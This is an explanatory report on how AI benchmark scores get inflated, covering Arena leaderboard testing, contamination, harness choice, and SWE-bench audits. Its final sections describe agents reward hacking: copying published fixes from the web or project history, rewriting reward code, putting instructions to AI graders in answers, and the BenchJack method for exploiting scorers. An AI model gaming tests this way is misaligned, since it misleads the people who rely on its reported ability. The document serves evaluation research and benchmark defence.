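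The paper's simulation is less convincing. In one place Singh and colleagues report that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. In the same set-up, testing more variants could not produce a smaller gain. Arena objected that the result depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation does not distinguish between choosing a better model, which a leaderboard should help with, and choosing a lucky score.

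The note is right. For the best of 10 variants to stand 100 points above their average, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. Chance error is much smaller than that, so most of such a gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants. The identical copies had margins of roughly 20 points either way, which means a standard error of about 10. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would score 20 points above their average. A model with 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 against evenly matched opponents, which reduces that gap to about 13 points, close to Arena's figure. Luck alone could therefore plausibly add 10 to 20 points. That barely changes how often a model wins, but it can move the model up several places on a crowded leaderboard on the day its developer announces it.

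The two sides also disagreed about who could test privately. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. But it also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the old wording was unclear on this. Many of the paper's contributors, including its first author, work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study because Arena seemed to be showing Cohere's model to voters too rarely. Arena pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, including image models.

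### Unequal access to data

Private tests let a developer see what Arena's visitors ask, as well as choose among scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of the platform's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. The shares differed partly because Arena showed some developers' models more often. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, while no model from Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. Submitting more variants also helped, raising Cohere's share of prompts from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Arena had effectively stopped showing 205 models, although it listed only 47 as retired.

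Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also accused Singh and colleagues of undercounting open models, which made up 40.9% by Arena's own statistics. Most of the difference comes from how the paper categorizes models. It counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9% of the data, and adding them to the 29.7% gives 38.6%.

It is harder to establish whether the extra data raises scores. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on mixtures with increasing shares of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that the experiment measured no human votes, because an AI model judges ArenaHard's fixed set of 500 prompts. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings. That makes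 some effect on Arena itself likely, but a correlation across ordinary models is weak evidence about one trained on Arena's own prompts, and the gain on Arena may be a different size.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and one of its models, Maverick, immediately ranked second on Arena. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they did not find Maverick better than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" on the leaderboard, which was not the model those users had.

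In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles for outsiders to inspect and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Luck may have contributed to Maverick's rank, but the main fault was that the score belonged to a model the public could not get, which even perfect measurement would not have fixed.

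In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Reporting such results together makes one product appear to have the strengths of several models, though no user can get all of those strengths at once.

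Not every score Meta published was misleading. It reported 69.8% for Maverick on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, got 67%, and the difference is within the margin of error.

### Arena's later rules

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every result, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time, but Arena did neither. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models and about 400 public ones, so private testing was a large part of Arena's work. Arena still lets developers test several variants under anonymous labels and receive the results privately, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026.

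Some of the other rules are stricter. A developer that wants a score at launch for a model available only on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena takes it off the leaderboard until the model can be retested. This directly addresses what happened with Maverick. The April rules let a developer choose its model's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, apparently a newer version of the rules, no longer mentions that option.

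Arena relies on new votes to guard against lucky scores. In its reply to the paper, it planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Under the April rules, Arena marks every privately tested model as "preliminary" after release until it has "enough" fresh votes, but the rules set no number.

How much of a lucky gain remains after release also depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If a variant gained 20 points by luck from 1,200 votes before release, and Arena pools those votes with 2,000 new ones, about 7.5 of the points remain. Discarding the old votes would remove all 20 at once. Arena can do this, as its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes cast on or after 1 July.

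### Choosing the test conditions

A developer that has settled on a single model can still choose how to test it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software, by up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. A developer could gain more from a new harness than from running the test many times and keeping the best score. The computer that runs the test also matters. Anthropic found that a strict memory limit could end a coding task that would otherwise have succeeded.

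Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, and the choice of provider made an even larger difference in Epoch AI's tests. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Most of the gap came from malfunctions, such as providers cutting answers short or refusing requests when they were busy. For this experiment, Epoch AI marked a request as wrong if it still failed after three retries. Such faults lower scores, so a developer is unlikely to inflate its own results this way. But a developer could make a rival look worse by testing the rival's model through a poor provider and publishing the comparison.

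Small changes in wording mattered less. Epoch AI tested one OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and settings, and its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, differences of this size can easily arise by chance. A developer that tried all the settings and published the 80% would still be choosing the best of many results. Testing three harnesses with three prompts, and running each combination three times, gives 27 scores to choose from.

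Developers change their methods between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic switched between averaging 5 and 10 runs on GPQA. For AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers from its o1 model, then of 8 answers from o3. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI tested o3 on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of technical problems with the rest. Such changes make scores hard to compare, but they are not evidence of cherry-picking. If anything, taking the most common of 8 answers instead of 64 would tend to lower a score.

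In the best direct check, Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on eight models, one per developer, and found no significant difference from the published score for any of them. One of the published scores came from an outside evaluator. Of the other seven, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged about 1 point higher, which is also within the range of chance. Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could have missed a small gain from selection. But it makes large inflation from selection unlikely on GPQA Diamond, which needs only a simple harness. Selection could inflate scores more on tests that require a complicated harness.

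A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the harness used to run it. The benchmark requires models to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in context during a long task. The 37-point difference is larger than the gap between Astra's lower score and the 30.16% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored in July.

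OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and it declined to call Astra a general intelligence. Both scores are real measurements, so the dispute is about what conclusions each can support. To rank models, evaluators should give them all the same harness, because a developer that tunes the software to the test may gain points that its model would not earn elsewhere. However, the standard harness may understate what a model can do with the best available software. The higher score is therefore more relevant for a dangerous ability, especially if users will get the same software that produced it.

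## Training on the test and training for the test

Switching harnesses or publishing the best of many runs can raise a benchmark score without changing the model. Training changes the model, and it can raise the score in four ways. The model may train on the benchmark's questions, on paraphrases of them, on similar tasks, or in reinforcement-learning environments that resemble the benchmark. These environments are simulated workspaces in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards each success.

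Copied test questions are contamination, and researchers agree that they don't belong in training data. Practice and training in look-alike environments are test-task training, which some developers describe in their technical reports. Paraphrases are harder to classify, because they often get into the data by accident but can have much the same effect as copies. In every case, any gain that carries over to new work is real ability, and the rest is score inflation.

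### Copied questions and paraphrases

A model that trains on a question and its answer may learn that answer and nothing else. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much such training helps on other questions. They trained Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, on half of a benchmark with worked answers from a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. They repeated this with paraphrases, counting a training item as a paraphrase if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, however different the wording. They also used a related test of the same skill to check whether the model had learned anything more general.

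The table gives Olmo 3's accuracy in percent on two of the benchmarks. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises, and its related test, HumanEval, is another set of programming problems. MuSR is a set of long stories that require several steps of reasoning, and its related test, TrueDetective, is a set of detective puzzles.

| Benchmark and extra training | Half used in training | Other half | Related test |
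|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, paraphrases | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MuSR, none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, paraphrases | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |

When trained on copied MBPP exercises, the model mostly learned those particular answers. Paraphrased exercises helped less on the half it had trained on but more everywhere else, including on HumanEval, so it apparently learned some programming. On MuSR, either kind of training raised scores on both halves by about 20 points but didn't raise the TrueDetective score. The model seems to have learned how MuSR's stories work without becoming a better reasoner in general, which Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalisation. They admit that the evidence against a general improvement is weak, because Olmo 3 scored barely above guessing on TrueDetective,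 and a test that is far too hard may not show a modest gain. On a third benchmark, made up of logic puzzles, paraphrases hardly helped, and one mixture lowered the score by more than 8 points.

They also searched 1% of Olmo 3's general text, and all the data from its later training stages, for benchmark problems that were already there. They found at least one paraphrase of every MBPP exercise and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test drawn from programming contests. One dataset contained word-for-word copies of about half the logic puzzles in a benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since corrected this. Anyone could find the mistake because the data is public, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated.

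To test the effect of a realistic amount of paraphrasing, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples paraphrase any given MBPP exercise, and added MuSR paraphrases at that rate to the training data of three small models. On the MuSR questions they had not paraphrased, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without paraphrases. Accidental contamination probably seldom has a larger effect, because the rate comes from beginners' programming exercises, which are common on the web, while the search had found no natural paraphrases of MuSR. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the version trained without paraphrases got worse during training.

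### Practice on similar tasks

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined how much of the apparent progress between generations of models came from practice for the tests. They tested 56 base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chatbots, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers' technical reports started to mention exam-style material in training data.

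Newer models often use more computing power, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. For each benchmark, they fitted

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

where r is the score from guessing, C the computing power used in training, and c the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

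They then trained every model on the same set of practice questions before testing it again. For MMLU, the set was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions taken from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead disappeared on both tests. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar questions.

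Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the lead by giving the practice material to copies of the older models. Those copies outperformed the originals by about as much as the newer models had, and the gap closed again when all the models received a further round of practice. Changing the question format could also create or remove the lead. In a cloze test, the model is given the question without a list of options, and the evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. Newer models had no significant lead on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in cloze form, but gained a large one when the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. They lost their lead on MMLU when the team converted it to cloze form. The newer models were therefore better at multiple-choice exams, but not necessarily more knowledgeable.

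The GSM8K result could also reflect a real gain in ability. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model more than the test format, so the gap may have closed because the older models caught up in arithmetic, in which case the newer models' lead was also real. The experiment does establish that this lead came from the choice of training material and not from more efficient use of computing power.

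Training for the test changes how models rank. After all the models received equal training of this kind, they moved by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. The rankings of image models changed much less on the rebuilt ImageNet.

Equal practice is a good remedy when an evaluator can retrain the models and has enough suitable material. It is hard to apply to the leading commercial models, which outsiders usually cannot retrain freely. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and all 56 predate the current generation. The team also found similar effects in 36 instruction and chat models, so the problem isn't limited to models that haven't yet been trained to follow instructions or chat.

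### Environments that resemble a benchmark

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task many times, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A developer that wants a higher coding score can build environments that, like the benchmark, contain a program, a bug report and a hidden set of checks. The model may learn habits that help with any program, such as reproducing a fault before repairing it, but it may also learn habits that only suit this kind of checker, such as stopping as soon as the code would pass the likely checks.

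Training for a test can raise scores without copying any of its questions, so a search for copies can't settle whether the gain is real. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. It checks for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Even if such a search found no matches, it would not show whether a model that improved on Terminal-Bench after this training had also improved at command-line work in general. To find out, someone would have to test the model on command-line work that looks different from the benchmark.

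There is little public evidence on training for a benchmark with reinforcement-learning environments. Spiesberger and colleagues exclude these environments from their study, and their MuSR result suggests only that large gains can be limited to one style of task. Whether the same happens with environments is an open question. It is important for coding agents because a developer can tailor the environments to a benchmark as closely as it likes.

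### How evaluators look for contamination

Developers usually search the training data for strings of text that also occur in the test and delete the matches. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for shared sequences of 13 words, and for GPT-4 it looked for shared strings of 50 characters. Such filters miss most paraphrases. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the paraphrases they had found, the best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces paraphrases. All the filters together removed 11% for CodeForces and less than 1% for MBPP. A text search also requires access to the training data, which most developers do not share.

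Outsiders can instead check whether a model has memorized the test. One way is to measure the probability the model assigns to the test's exact wording, which should be unusually high if it has seen the text before. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) points out that this method can't be used on most models available only over the internet, because their developers do not release the probabilities. The paper proposes giving a model the same task in several separate sessions, on the theory that a remembered solution will come out the same each time while a reasoned one will vary. Identical solutions would be a useful hint of memorization on a complicated task, but an easy task with one obvious solution would also produce them.

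A memory probe doesn't measure how much memorization raised a model's score, since the model might have solved the questions anyway. A clean result doesn't rule out contamination either. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, researchers compared leading models' successful solutions with the original human ones and found far less resemblance than copying from memory would produce. They acknowledge that a model could still have remembered which file to change and then written the change itself.

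Another approach is to use only questions that appeared after the model's training data ends, which reduces contamination a good deal but does not eliminate it. This works best when the material is new, and software often is not, because programmers reuse old code in new projects. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 code repositories (project folders) that appeared online after three models' reported cutoff dates. Depending on the model, 68 to 82 of them still showed signs of memorisation. Chance alone would account for about 29 at the significance level used, so perhaps 7 to 9% of the repositories contained code the model had memorised.

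### Estimating inflation with a fresh test

An evaluator can also write new questions in the style of the old ones and see whether scores fall. Suppose a model suspected of contamination scores 80 on the old test and 70 on the fresh one. Some of the drop may come from harder questions. To find out how much, the evaluator gives both tests to a comparison model that has never seen the old questions, and its score falls from 60 to 56. If those 4 points are the effect of difficulty, then

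estimated inflation = (80 − 70) − (60 − 56) = 6 points

The calculation assumes that, without contamination, the fresh test would have lowered both models' scores by the same number of points, but this may not hold for models of different strength. On the rebuilt ImageNet, a model that was 20 points better on the old test lost about 2 points less on the new one. If the same were true here, difficulty would explain only about 2 points of the suspect model's drop, and the inflation would be about 8 points. If harder questions lowered every model's score by the same fraction, difficulty would explain about 5 points and the inflation would be slightly below 5. A comparison model with a score near 80 would largely remove this uncertainty, but it is hard to find a strong model whose training data certainly did not include a popular test.

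With 1,000 questions in each test, chance adds a margin of error of about 6 points either way to the 6-point estimate, if it affects the two models' scores independently. The margin is smaller in practice because both models answer the same questions, but an evaluator could learn very little from a test with only 200 questions.

The best-known fresh test is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 arithmetic problems that people at the data company Scale AI wrote to match GSM8K. To make the two tests equally hard, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, matched the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers. When they gave people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.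 Two models trained only on data from before 2021, when GSM8K appeared, also did about equally well on both tests, but models that old solve so few such problems that a difference would be hard to detect.

Scores fell by up to 8% on GSM1k. Most versions of Microsoft's Phi and of the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to drop more, which suggests partial memorisation. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models had also been trained on GSM8K but could solve such problems without relying on memorisation. They point out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and that the company is unlikely to have removed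 GSM8K from the training data for that model alone.

GSM1k is now out of date, since leading models were already scoring above 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024. Like any new test in an old style, it could also detect memorised answers but not gains from practising the format. Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR-trained model gained 20 points on questions it had never seen, so an evaluator who wrote new MuSR stories would have found no drop and declared the score sound. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a related test next to each benchmark, chosen so that the model scores well above chance on it.

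### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, the source of the best-documented recent case, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. Each task gives the model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code from before the fix, and the model has to write a fix. Hidden tests taken from the original programmers' work then check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works. The bug reports and fixes were public before the benchmark existed, and AI developers commonly train models on such projects.

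OpenAI noticed early on that some of the checks were unfair. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on the new version became a standard part of launch announcements. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the remaining tasks were causing the slowdown.

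*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 23 February 2026, reports two faults in the benchmark. The first is in the checks. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In one case the checks required a function name that the task never mentioned, so a correct repair under any other name failed. In another, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the checks covered all three although the task described only one.

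The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because models struggled with them. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of these 82 would score about 84%. The leading models were therefore close to the highest score that a model could reasonably reach without training on the test.

The second fault is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 rounds. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the report for some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The published GPT-5.2 example is weaker evidence because the question already contained most of the idea behind the repair. OpenAI gave examples but did not say how many tasks each model remembered. *Schrödinger's Code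 Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a newer group of models. In its version of the test, human experts revealed each report bit by bit and checked whether the model added details it had not been told. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, often by naming the right file or function, and recalled parts of the actual repair or the checks on more than 18%.

Faulty checks usually lower a score by failing correct work, whereas contamination raises it. Contamination helps especially when the checks enforce a requirement that the task does not state, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet that requirement. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the checks required but the task description did not mention, and the software version that introduced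 it. Those 31 tasks account for 6 points on the benchmark, although the model may have guessed some of the requirements.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Anthropic kept using it, but according to *SWE Atlas*, the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening the tasks for signs of memorisation and excluding suspicious ones from the headline score. That is better than ignoring the problem, but it lets a developer decide which tasks count towards its own result.

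### Disguised repositories

Chen and colleagues also tried to measure how much familiarity helped the models. They kept the tasks the same but disguised the projects by rewording the reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code, and rewriting the faulty passages to look different but behave identically. Each model then attempted both versions.

| Model | Original (%) | Disguised (%) | Drop (points) |
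|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 14.4 |

Chen and colleagues tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop is not comparable with the others. Most of the drop came from renaming. Rewording the report alone did not change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points. The models also had to search much more. On one task in Django, a popular framework for building websites, a model needed 37 steps with the familiar names and 217 with the disguised ones, though it made the same repair both times.

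A disguise could simply make a task harder, so Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the disguise, which they take to mean that the disguise removes familiarity without adding difficulty. This is the right check, but it is weak because the sample is small and they ran it on only one model. On the old tasks, the disguise cost GPT-5.4-mini about a quarter of its successes. The same proportional loss on the new tasks would have been only four or five successes, which chance variation could easily hide.

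The gap between the model's 46.8% on Verified and its 17.3% on the new tasks is not a reliable measure of inflation, because the new tasks may be much harder and there is no clean comparison model to show by how much.

The drop in the table also reflects more than contamination. A model can know Django from documentation and discussions without having seen any of the test questions, and that knowledge is useful to a programmer who works on Django. The 6 to 11 points that the other three models lost are an estimate of how much familiarity with famous projects, including memorised repairs, adds to the score.

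### SWE-bench Pro and the retraction

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases in this benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the total, were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. Some checks were too strict and some instructions were incomplete or misleading, much as in Verified, but other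 checks were too lax and accepted partial repairs.

The retraction was based on these faulty tasks, not on contamination. SWE-bench Pro had a separate weakness. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that the benchmark's public version could leave later project history on the machine, where an agent could look up the fix during the test.

If 34.1% of the tasks were broken, as the audit found, only 65.9% were sound, so the model with the top score, 80.3%, must have passed broken tasks worth at least 14 points. Lax checks, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, could account for some of those points. The remaining points, about 5, must come from tasks with overly strict checks or bad instructions. OpenAI does not say whether the model guessed the missing requirements, remembered them, or passed tasks that the engineers called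 broken but a good programmer could still pass.

The two faults need separate remedies. Pro used less familiar tasks, which reduced contamination, but it still took them automatically from programmers' past work, and its checks were no fairer. The programmers had written those checks to confirm one particular repair, often after a long discussion that the model isn't shown. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write tasks specifically for testing models. This should help with both faults, at a much higher cost per task.

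### When training for a test is legitimate

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defend test-task training by comparing it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban such training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to prepare. The researchers would likewise let every developer train for the test, then give all models the same preparation before comparing them.

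Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a broader version of the argument, in which a developer may aim to include every common task in the training data so that users rarely ask for anything unfamiliar. If that works, it matters little to users whether the model's skill is deep or shallow. They answer that developers should then say openly that the score represents coverage of familiar tasks, and that even very good coverage may not amount to an ability to handle new tasks.

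The argument is convincing when the test is a fair sample of the work people want done and the training covers that work broadly. A model that has practised repairing thousands of varied programs is more useful to programmers, so its higher score is deserved. The argument is much less convincing for MMLU, because hardly anyone needs a model that is good at picking from four options. SWE-bench Verified falls in between, because its tasks are real work but involve only repairs to 12 well-known Python projects. A model's score on it may be fair for someone who maintains Django but too high for a company whose private code no model has seen. In his talk *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026), Nick Heiner uses "benchmaxxing" to mean training that raises scores in ways that don't benefit users.

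The Olympic comparison is also limited because equal practice can restore a fair order among models but does not show how well any of them will do the users' work, which is what matters for a release. The defence does not extend easily to training on safety tests either, since good behaviour learned for the test may not appear elsewhere. For ordinary abilities, a developer that considers its training legitimate can support the claim by testing the same model on similar work in an unfamiliar form, such as repairs to private code in another programming language, and publishing the two scores together.

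## Models that raise the score without doing the task

A developer can publish an inflated score even after training only on varied, realistic tasks and keeping every test question out of the training data. An agent, which is a model that works on a computer over many steps, may find a way to pass a test without doing the task. This is called reward hacking, and it depends on the test's design as well as on the model.

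### Why training favours whatever passes

In reinforcement learning, an attempt that passes the check without doing the task gets the same reward as one that does it, so training makes both more likely.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at difficult coding tasks. In 990 of them it works honestly and passes 2% of the time, which gives about 20 passes. In the other ten it stumbles on a trick that passes 90% of the time, which gives nine more. The trick accounts for 1% of the attempts but 31% of the passes. If the next version of the model were trained only to imitate the attempts that passed, it would use the trick 31% of the time, and the version after that about 95%. Real training moves in smaller steps, and the model's honest work improves along the way, but training still favors a trick whenever it passes more often than honest work.

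A developer can cause this unintentionally by overlooking a gap in the check. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to learn to land an aircraft gently. It got a perfect score by producing a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded the force as zero.

Reward hacking learned in training can also carry over to new tasks. Zhong and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models trained on simple tasks with easy loopholes went on to exploit more complicated loopholes, sometimes by rewriting the code that calculated their reward. Reward hacking can therefore affect even a benchmark that nobody has used for training.

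### Where the loopholes are

Some tests leave the answer where the agent can access it, such as in a file on the same machine or on a public web page. An agent that copies it submits a correct answer without doing the task.

Other tests have checks that are too weak. A scoring rule may look for a keyword, or test one easy property of the answer, and so accept work that fails to do the job. (The faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified mostly had the opposite effect and rejected good work.)

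The most damaging flaw is scoring code that the agent can influence. This happens when the agent and the scorer share a machine, or when the scorer relies on reports from software the agent could change. If an AI model does the grading, the agent may be able to put instructions to the grader in its answer. An agent that can change its score doesn't have to solve the task, and the same method often works on every task in the benchmark.

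### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight prominent agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's program solved none of the tasks but scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

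Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe the team's auditing tool, BenchJack, and apply it to ten benchmarks with more than 8,600 tasks. BenchJack guides a coding agent through three stages:

1. Map how the benchmark runs and scores a task, including every point where the scorer handles something that the tested model could have altered.
2. Search for eight known types of flaw, which are finer divisions of the kinds described above.
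3. Write a program that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks, run it, and improve it.

The program must use the benchmark's official procedure, and only information and actions that a model would have during the test. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, but not on AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for one trick to work on all of them. The OSWorld score had risen from 73% in April to above 90%, so these scores probably depend on the auditors' effort as well as the benchmark's weaknesses.

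BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and many would do little harm on their own.

Wang and colleagues suggest repairing benchmarks with a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions and an automated cycle in which one agent patches the benchmark and BenchJack attacks it again. One round of patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds, that share was below 10% on those four, and zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a test of using websites. SWE-bench Verified and the command-line test Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after patching. Wang and colleagues blame basic design choices that patches cannot undo, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process.

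"Zero" means that BenchJack found no further exploits, though another attacker might find some. The attacking and patching agents both ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so they may well miss the same exploits.

The audit shows that someone could get a worthless high score on these benchmarks, but not that anyone has published one. BenchJack was instructed to break the tests and could study the scoring code, whereas a model under test has to come across the flaw while working on something else. Finding out whether a published score is inflated requires examining what the model did. Wang and colleagues cite the case of IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from records of the projects' later history. About 20 of its 81 points are therefore in doubt, although it might have solved some of those tasks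 without copying.

### Claude Opus 4.8 without the answers

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, compared scores with and without access to the answers. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro in the usual set-up and 73.0% in a sealed one. The sealed set-up blocked the internet, except for downloads of software packages, and removed each project's stored history, so the 14.1-point drop measures the combined effect of both changes. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also lists the internet and stored history as routes to the answers.

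An AI auditor read all 731 of the model's attempts in the usual set-up. The model had found the published fix on the web in 57% of the attempts and in the project's history in 9%. Of the successful attempts, 63% relied on a fix the model had looked up.

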